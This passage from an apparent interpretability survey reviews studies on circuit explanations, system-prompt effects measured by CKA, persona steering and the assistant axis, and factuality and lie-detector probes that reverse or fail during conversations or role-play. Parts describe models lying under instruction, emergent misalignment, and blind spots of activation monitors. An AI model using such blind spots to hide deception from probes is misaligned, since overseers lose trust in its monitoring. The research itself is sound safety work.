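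Their method assigns such labels automatically, then tests them by swapping one state's features for another's. With the best choice of features and strength for each pair, the swap redirected the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Random features succeeded in 0.7%, and the features with the most influence in the graph in 4.2%, with a similar search over strengths. For questions about painters' first names, the success rate was only 18.9%, so labels that work well for one kind of fact may work poorly for another.

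### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

An earlier experiment shows that an explanation can fail on new inputs even when the model continues to work as before. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict closing brackets, and the test counted only those at least ten positions from their matching opening bracket.

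In a known solution to this task, the first layer works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The trained models seemed to do something similar. They were perfect on bracket patterns that had appeared in training but with different kinds of bracket, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than in training.

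To interpret the second layer, the researchers simplified the vectors that determine its attention in two ways, both computed from a sample of 1,000 training sequences. One method kept only the few dimensions along which the vectors varied most. The other sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's center. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, although the original still got almost all of them right. A researcher who trusted the simplified model would have expected the original to generalize much worse than it did.

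The strongest dimensions contained coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This helps to tell depth 4 from depth 5, but not from depth 6. Familiar sequences seldom required the finer distinctions, so discarding them did little harm on those sequences.

Another simplification, which used no data, gave all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on one kind of unfamiliar input, new patterns, but did slightly better than the original on another, deeper nesting. Someone who relied on it would therefore have overestimated the model's performance on deeper nesting.

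Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java to predict code one character at a time. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though not less often on more deeply nested Java. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

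In the tasks with names and boxes, the model may have used different components for different wordings. In the bracket experiment, the simplification instead removed information that the model was using all along, and the familiar inputs were too easy to reveal the loss. Computing the simplification from more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be very important for generalization and still account for little of the variation in the vectors.

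### When a good score doesn't identify the mechanism

In all of these experiments, a high score on a test set was compatible with more than one account of the model. Lin and Liu (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." A validation score, such as faithfulness, describes what happened when researchers intervened on the model. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers also need assumptions that rule out the alternatives.

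Lin and Liu list three conditions for activation patching: the components under study must include every causal path to the behavior, patching must not activate parallel paths that are normally dormant, and the measured quantity must reflect the behavior of interest. They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which patching the apparently correct direction for a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The effect alone could not show which direction the model normally uses.

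Lin and Liu checked how often papers state such assumptions. Of ten papers they chose deliberately rather than at random, none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight of the ten relied at least partly on a validation score in place of a stated assumption that their causal claim needed. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and found that between 19 and 26 made this substitution, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The coders also credited none of the 30 with a dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because they read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue. The audits show that the substitution occurs in several branches of the field, but they can't establish how common it is.

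They propose that authors

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, or say how the results would change without it or what finding would count against it;
- discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, or that the field is too young for formal requirements. Lin and Liu reply that papers without causal claims would be exempt, and that the rest already depend on these assumptions, stated or not. They acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

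Their list of assumptions for patching omits the one Rai and colleagues tested, that the model processes every example in the dataset in the same way. Researchers could state and test all three listed assumptions on their full set of prompts and still present two mechanisms as one. To claim a single circuit for a task, they would have to add this fourth assumption and test it by finding circuits on separate parts of the data and swapping them between the parts.

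## What a system prompt changes inside a model

The circuit experiments changed the wording of the task itself, but a company that deploys a model can change the system prompt and leave the user's words alone. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system prompts alter each layer of 17 instruction-following models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put 20 short system prompts before 100 general questions and compared the activations with those from runs without one. They conclude that personas and formatting instructions restructure much of a model's processing, while safety instructions barely change it. The evidence for the large effects is good, but the claim about safety instructions depends on a property of the measure.

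### Comparing a layer with and without the prompt

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the tokens in a text are arranged relative to one another. Let X hold a layer's activations in the run without the system prompt, with one row for each of the n tokens, and let Y hold the activations on the same tokens in the run with it. Subtracting from each column its average over the tokens gives X̄ and Ȳ. Then

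CKA = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖² / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖ · ‖ȲᵀȲ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the arrangement is the same in both runs, even if the system prompt has rotated it or enlarged it uniformly, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

Usama and Chang average CKA over the 100 questions and count a layer as changed if the average falls below 0.95. A prompt's penetration depth is the share of layers it changes, so a prompt that changes 10 of a model's 40 layers has a depth of 25%. Comparisons under identical prompts, which measure noise, gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below that average. The table gives the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

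| Category | One of its four prompts | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

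The difference between safety and minimal prompts is not statistically significant. The gap between persona and safety prompts also appears in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, it is 81.5% for personas against 9.1% for safety prompts, and in Qwen2.5 72B, 33.0% against 5.1%. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts are slightly longer than the persona prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, depth also varies by model, from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo 2 7B.

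The category names are a little misleading because two of the persona prompts also dictate the form of the answer. The Python programmer must write only code, and the Shakespearean actor must answer in iambic pentameter. The domain prompts only assign a profession. The instructions about form may explain part of the gap between the two categories, although the grumpy old man prompt, which has none, still changed 47.8% of layers.

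### What centering removes

Subtracting the average removes any change that is the same at every token. Suppose three tokens have the activations (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), and a system prompt adds (10, −5) to each. After centering, both sets become (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the CKA between them is exactly 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes centering as a way to remove mean offsets.

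Adding one vector to every token is a standard way to steer a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this at a middle layer and changed how readily three models took on personas. CKA at that layer would have stayed at 1, though it could have fallen in later layers. When a safety prompt leaves CKA near 1, it may have barely changed the layer's activations, or it may have moved every token in roughly the same direction. This inference from the CKA formula doesn't establish how much of a safety prompt's effect is a shared shift of this kind.

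A purely constant shift is an extreme case. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took the same reply with and without a prompt, and at each token subtracted the activations without the prompt from those with it. With a prompt for sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. CKA should detect at least part of an effect that varies like this, but they studied prompts for traits and formats rather than safety.

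Usama and Chang argue that the instruction reaches the model but is not acted on. They trained a classifier to identify a prompt's category from the difference between the activations with and without that prompt. In the 14 smaller models, its accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. But these differences still contain the common shift that CKA removes, so a constant shift would also produce both high accuracy and high CKA. With only 19 prompts in the data, the classifier may also have learned to recognize individual prompts.

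The threshold can also exaggerate moderate differences. The paper shows that for small changes, 1 − CKA grows with the square of the change in the centered activations. If one prompt lowers CKA to 0.98, a similar change twice as large lowers it to about 0.92, and only the larger change takes CKA below the threshold.

Squaring also removes the sign, so CKA measures how much a layer changed but not in which direction. Across layers, the CKA scores for restrictive safety prompts correlate at 0.997 with those for a prompt that tells the model it has no restrictions. Usama and Chang infer that the two instructions engage nearly identical pathways, but two prompts that pushed the activations in exactly opposite directions would also give nearly identical scores.

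The choice of questions also matters, because an instruction to refuse violent requests rarely applies to questions about general knowledge or creative writing. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave eight chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with and without safety prompts. Different safety prompts moved the activation at the last token in similar directions, usually toward refusal. In Orca 2, compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2% or 3%, depending on the prompt. In Llama 2, refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to between 10% and 21%. These results show that a short safety prompt can substantially change activations and behavior when it is relevant to the questions. They don't establish that the shift is constant within a question, because the comparisons are between questions, at one token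 each.

### Whether the changed layers matter

To test whether layers with low CKA affect behavior, Usama and Chang ran each model on ten coding questions. They replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then did the same for the five least changed layers. They scored each output by the share of its lines that looked like code. Replacing the most changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, replacing them moved the score by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least changed layers. This is good evidence that the changed layers influence whether a model writes code, but the score can't detect a refusal or a more cautious answer.

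They also found that models with deeper penetration varied their answers more from prompt to prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.761. They measured variation as 1 minus the average overlap in wording between answers under different prompts. Because the correlation is across models, it doesn't imply that a prompt with shallow penetration has little effect. In SmolLM2 1.7B, system prompts changed the output considerably while CKA hardly changed. The prompts changed only 4.2% of its layers, yet its answers scored 0.493 for variation, compared with 0.683 for OLMo 2, where prompts changed 68.8% of the layers. Both models always chose the most likely next token, so all of this variation came from the prompts.

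### How a persona reaches the answer

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced the effect of a single word in the system prompt. They asked Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions under personas such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". For each pair of personas, they selected questions that the model got right under one and wrong under the other, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

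The largest effects came from the first few feed-forward layers and from attention layers in the middle of the model. In the first feed-forward layer, patching only the persona word had almost as much effect as patching every position. The early layers therefore seem to build a richer description of the persona at that word, which attention heads later carry to the answer. Several of these heads attended more strongly to racial identities than to other personas.

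The persona rarely had much effect. Negative adjectives lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.0027 compared with positive ones. The patching results therefore describe only the questions where changing one word changed the answer. A persona with a stronger effect might act through different parts of the model.

### Directions for occupations

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, looked for a direction for each of six occupations. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations under its default prompt from those under a role prompt. They then averaged the differences over questions from inside and outside the role's field to get a role vector.

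The vectors passed several tests in both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Thirty independent extractions of the same role's vector agreed closely. The vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who share most of their knowledge, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. In Qwen, vectors extracted from questions inside a role's field had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with vectors extracted from questions outside it when the role was the same, and 0.37 when the roles differed.

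Steering had a much larger effect in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, adding the vector raised the share of coherent answers fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same share as a role prompt produced. But on questions from the role's own field, steering reached 55.6%, compared with 80.0% for the prompt. In Llama, the best gain was 7.0 percentage points, and steering stayed about 20 points behind the prompt. Over a 30-turn conversation, steering did not make a role last longer than prompting did.

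So a direction can be reproducible and distinct from its neighbors without giving much control over the model. It is unclear why this happens in Llama. A vector for answering in French also worked in Qwen and failed in Llama, but the team notes that others have steered the same Llama model with vectors built differently.

A role could also be present in the activations without appearing clearly in the text. On questions outside the role's field, at most 35% of answers were fully in role under any condition. Vectors computed from these questions still pointed to the correct role for all six occupations in Qwen and five of six in Llama. A researcher looking only at the answers would often have concluded that the system prompt had no effect.

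### The assistant axis

The six role vectors shared a direction that accounted for between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest comparing this direction with the assistant axis, which Lu and colleagues found in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues wrote system prompts for 275 characters and had the model answer the same 240 questions as each character. They kept the replies that a judge model rated as in character and averaged the activations for each character. The direction along which these averages varied most ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's default persona lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but near the middle of the other main directions.

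The assistant axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. Steering away from the assistant end of this axis made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own name. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

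The conversation itself also moves a model along this axis. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one.

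Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold a model in place. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum value, the method changes an activation h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, an activation with a component of 3 along the axis receives an extra 2v, while one with a component of 6 doesn't change. Applying this rule at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, without reducing performance on the tested benchmarks.

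The right minimum depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, re-extracted the axis from Qwen3 32B in each of 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two English extractions had a cosine of 0.969 with each other. Two Swahili extractions had a cosine of 0.886, so noise explains only a little of the difference between Swahili and English. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary assistant state fell below the minimum set for English, so the method would alter ordinary replies as though the model had left its role. No human checked the translated prompts, so translation errors may contribute to the differences.

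The axis also describes the effect of a role prompt only coarsely. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only for measurement and looks for the features behind it. It describes a group of features that were barely active when the model wrote as the assistant, somewhat active in role-play and very active in stories. Role-play may therefore rely partly on whatever the model uses to write fiction.

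### Similar behavior by different routes

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona prompt works by moving activations along a steering vector that has the same effect on the text. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and built a steering direction for emotional acknowledgment from replies with and without such acknowledgment. Adding the direction made replies more empathic on a scale from 0 to 2.

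Persona prompts changed the same score by up to 0.74, but the cosine between the activations and the direction by at most 0.055. Because these numbers have different units, the useful comparison is with steering. In Llama and Mistral, steering changed the score and the cosine together, while personas often changed the score with little change in the cosine. The "cynical person" persona came closest to changing both. The team fitted the direction on the last token of each reply but averaged the persona activations over whole replies, which may have hidden some of the change in the cosine.

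Ha and colleagues also found that their three empathy directions together accounted for only 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared change that personas caused. This is weaker evidence, because a persona also changes vocabulary and subject matter, so most of the remaining 97% may have nothing to do with empathy.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared prompting and steering more directly. They measured the mismatch between the two as ‖Δₚ − Δₛ‖ / ‖Δₚ‖, where Δₚ is the change that a prompt makes to the activations and Δₛ is the change from steering. Without steering, the mismatch is 1. Steering toward sycophancy at a single layer raised it above 1 in that layer, so the activations were further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers the mismatch fell below 1, which suggests that the effects of prompting and steering partly converge before the output.

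The difference isn't inherent to steering. When the researchers trained vectors at every layer to imitate a prompt, with a strength that varied from token to token, the vectors matched the prompt more closely from layer 10 onward than a second prompt asking for the same trait in different words did. Varying the strength mattered most for formatting instructions. In Gemma 2 2B, a constant vector at one layer raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 10.6% to 10.7%, while a vector of varying strength reached 54.9% and a written instruction reached 66.8%. This fits the CKA results, since formatting instructions seem to need changes that differ between tokens, which CKA can detect.

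How well steering can replace a prompt also depends on the behavior. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, while prompting a Llama model scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. Steering vectors that work about equally well can also point in very different directions. Braun built vectors for the same behavior from different kinds of prompt, and the cosine between two of them could be as low as 0.07.

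A successful steering experiment therefore identifies one way to produce a behavior, but a system prompt may produce it in another way. For example, a monitor that tracks only the empathy direction could miss a system prompt that makes replies colder.

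## A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation still does so later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. The direction kept working on general science questions, but it often reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

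### Fitting and scoring the direction

The team had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They filtered the questions by hand, leaving sets in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing one of the two words.

For every question they ran the model twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. If the model had answered freely, they would have had an activation only for the answer it generated. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activation whether the answer was correct. They trained it on 90% of the generic questions, with no conversation before them, and kept the rest for testing.

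Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the true answer and a⁻ the false one. The margin is

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

A question whose true answer scores 3 and whose false answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −4 and −1, the same question adds −3. Because the margin is a sum, a few strongly reversed questions can outweigh many that kept their order. A shift shared by both answers does not change the margin. In one conversation, all the answers moved toward the nonfactual side, which would affect a monitor with a fixed threshold but not the margin.

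### Opposite day

The first test used a script of three exchanges. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees, then gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the direction separated true and false answers to held-out science questions much less well. After the two wrong answers, the direction had reversed, with true answers on the side where false ones had been and false answers on the other. A direction fitted on ethics questions also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

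The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, which suggests that the direction may always have tracked which answer the assistant is supposed to give, rather than factuality. Chat training encourages true answers, so in an ordinary conversation the expected answer is also the true one, just as the honest texts in a set of examples can also be the formal ones.

To separate truth from expectation, the team refitted the probe after adding opposite-day versions of the training questions. The true answer in those versions is no longer the expected one, so a probe that tracked expectation would get them wrong. The main conversation results all use this refitted direction, although the training labels may still be ambiguous in other ways.

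### Replaying two conversations

The team then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a role-play, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At different points, the researchers inserted generic questions and questions on the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. For the consciousness questions, they counted denial as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The answers to the chakra questions are less contested.

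In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
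| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A model that was only confused would get about half of the chakras questions right. Getting all of them wrong takes a consistent rule, such as answering as a believer in chakras would. The consciousness result is less clear. All three percentages in that row are multiples of 1/22, which suggests a set of 22 questions or a small multiple of that. With 22 questions, the score would be 8 correct, which is not reliably worse than guessing.

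Opposite day resembles the earlier example of a unit that outputs w × c, where an instruction set c to −1 for every input. In the chakras conversation, the sign also depends on the question, so someone who tested the probe on general facts late in the conversation would conclude that it still worked.

The stability of the generic questions is partly due to how the team chose the layer. They picked the one where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, including during the conversations, which favors layers where the probe keeps working on generic questions as the conversation changes. But the conditions came out in the same order in every layer where the probe worked at all, so the contrast between generic and topical questions doesn't depend on this choice.

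The topical margin also reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, rather than having somebody else's words replayed to it. For this test, the researchers repeated the user's side as closely as Gemma's replies allowed.

### Changing sides

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the direction swung back and forth, depending on which side the model was speaking for.

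A single exchange could also partly undo a reversal. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a user message saying that the model had been under evaluation and asking it to report anything problematic in its replies. The scripted reply criticizes the earlier conversation. The margin for chakras questions then rose substantially but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

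Fiction had much less effect. In two tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant told one. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margins. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations had. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more to a role it appears to have been playing than to explicit fiction. That is plausible, but the stories and conversations also differed in wording and number of turns. A better test would make the same claims in a story and in a conversation.

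### Smaller models and a method without labels

The reversals were strong in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version. The 4-billion version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B could not serve as a second test of the conversations because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even with no conversation before them.

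The team also tried contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed as a way to find a truth direction without labeled answers. It takes each question with "yes" and with "no" filled in, and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The loss for one question is

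[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for settling on 0.5 for both.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can also reach the minimum loss. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. In one experiment, they added a sentence to each movie review saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The method then mostly learned Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

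Lampinen and colleagues ran the search 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose directions classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy before any conversation. After the conversations, these directions often scored at or below chance on the topical questions. They also often scored below chance on generic questions, on which the direction fitted with labels had remained accurate. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that methods of this kind would struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

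### Steering that changes its effect

For steering, the researchers fitted a different direction. They read it at the last token before the answer, where it predicts whether "yes" is correct. Adding this direction made the model more inclined to say yes to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more inclined to say no after the chakras conversation.

On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation. So a developer who tests a steering vector in one long conversation can't rely on it in another. The experiment doesn't show whether the direction in the margin experiments influences the model's answers, because that direction comes from a later position, where the answer is already present.

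### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues favor the view that the model's representations rearrange to fit whatever role it is playing. The alternative is that the conversation changes something more like the model's beliefs. Their evidence for role-play is the swings in the argument, the partial recovery after self-criticism, and the similar effects of replayed and genuine conversations.

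This is good evidence against a belief that persists once it has changed. It is weaker evidence against a belief that changes with every new speaker, since that would produce the same margins as playing a role. To distinguish such a belief from a role, researchers need a second measure of what the model treats as true, one that could stay the same while the model plays a role.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a reversal. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They scored false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers changed these scores by only 0.05. When the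 researchers presented such a claim as the model's own answer and asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model maintained the claim 14.2% of the time, and it often retracted the claim while staying in character.

Another kind of training had a deeper effect. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can start to misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In such a model, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28 toward true, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time across all the topics tested.

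Role-play from a system prompt also had little effect on the truth representation. Still, for all 15 characters, false statements that the character would have accepted lost less of their score than those the character would have rejected.

These results support the idea that the model performs a role while its underlying knowledge stays stable, but they are hard to reconcile with the Gemma experiments, where a role reversed the direction. Sturgeon and colleagues took their readings at the end of a whole statement in the user's message, while the Gemma experiments took them at a one-word answer in the assistant's reply. Moving the statements into the assistant's turn made little difference, so the speaker alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Perhaps a bare "Yes" carries more information about whether an answer suits the role than a full sentence about the aether does, but nobody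 has tested this.

The choice of probe matters as well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on false answers that models had written in character, for example as flat-earthers, and many of the probes failed to flag them. So even when the margin is negative, another direction in the same activations could still mark the chakras answers as false.

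### Where the direction turns

Lampinen and colleagues did not find the mechanism behind the reversals. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case in *Representations in Motion*. They told a model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed a factuality direction at every layer by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. At the layers where activations for true and false statements first separate, the honest and lying directions are roughly parallel. They turn apart through the middle layers until they are at right angles, and they are nearly opposite by the later layers.

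The same rotation appeared when a system prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It also appeared in a task about left and right as seen by another person, so it isn't specific to truth. In the lying task, Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. This moved both the answer and the direction toward the lying condition, while copying the outputs of the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but leave open whether one produces the other.

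Gemma's conversations seem to lack the initial stage in which the order is normal. The reversal was already present around layers 24 to 26, the first layers where the probe worked reliably. A role built up over several turns may work differently from an instruction to lie, or this probe may have been unable to detect an earlier stage.

Smaller changes of direction are common. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared four models' truth vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The angle between the two vectors was close to 90 degrees in early layers, fell sharply toward the middle layers, and then leveled off or rose again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training consistently produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

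Some evidence also suggests that models use such directions. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and tested whether the representation of the conclusion moved along it too. Their results suggest that the direction is one of the causes of the inferences a model draws from its prompt. They also found that probes often respond to preceding sentences that should not affect whether a statement is true.

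### A prompt that rearranges familiar words

Context can reorganize a model's representations of ordinary words as well as of answers. In *ICLR* (in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of words produced by a random walk between neighbors on the grid. As the list grew, the model became good at naming a valid next word. The average activations for the sixteen words, plotted along their two main dimensions, also came to resemble the grid.

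To measure this, the team used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbors have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, which the team took as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it.

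When the words were the days of the week, arranged in a scrambled ring, the normal weekly ring remained in the two strongest dimensions and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order, so anyone who looked only at the two strongest dimensions would have missed the structure that matched its behavior. Similarly, the normal order of true and false answers could remain throughout a conversation in dimensions that a factuality probe doesn't measure.

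Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a less exciting account of the grid. Previous-token heads add information about each word's predecessor, which in a random walk is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector eᵢ becomes roughly

eᵢ + the average of its neighbors' vectors.

One such step turns sixteen random vectors into a recognizable grid. In the real model, ablating the 32 strongest previous-token heads destroyed the grid and cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Ablating the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid intact, so an intact grid isn't enough for the task. The simple mixing rule doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after a long list.

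In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and a representation of the whole structure both contribute. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words, and found the two arrangements in separate dimensions. They also copied late-layer activations at the final word from a prompt based on one structure into a prompt based on the other. This raised the scores of neighbors from the first structure, including pairs that never appeared in the receiving prompt. But the prompt that supplied the activations was 1,400 words long and almost certainly contained those pairs, so the activations may just have carried a prediction that induction heads had already made.

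Models make limited use of the new arrangement. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The representations of the words rearranged about equally well whether the walk appeared in the user's message or in the model's own reply, but the models reliably predicted a valid next word only when the walk was in their own reply. They also struggled to learn rules such as "go two steps down" from examples, reaching about 40% on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates.

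The reversed factuality direction might likewise have no effect on the model's behavior. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily test whether it does, and that asking the model a question may itself change the role it is playing. They also tried only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, so it is unknown how often ordinary conversations produce a reversal.

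## Truth and lie probes trained in one kind of situation

The factuality direction that reversed in Gemma's conversations came from a probe. If another property matches truth on every training example, a probe's training data can't distinguish the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up a small game that creates this problem by design. A probe trained in the game can make it seem that a model no longer represents the truth, when the truth is still easy to read from its activations.

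### An ally and a rival

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by saying that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well gives an ally the true value and a rival the false one. In the main version, every prompt randomly assigns a letter to each value and the model answers with a letter, so a probe can't find the answer's meaning just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

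Let T be the true bit and A the answer the game prescribes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict T from the model's activations, using only ally trials. On these trials A = T, so training a probe to predict A would use the same examples and labels and produce the same probe.

On rival trials, A = 1 − T. The probe's AUROC for truth is the chance that a random rival trial with T = 1 scores above a random one with T = 0. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a trial with A = 1 scores above one with A = 0. But the rival trials with A = 1 are the ones with T = 0, so the second comparison is the first one turned around. If ties count as half, then

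AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

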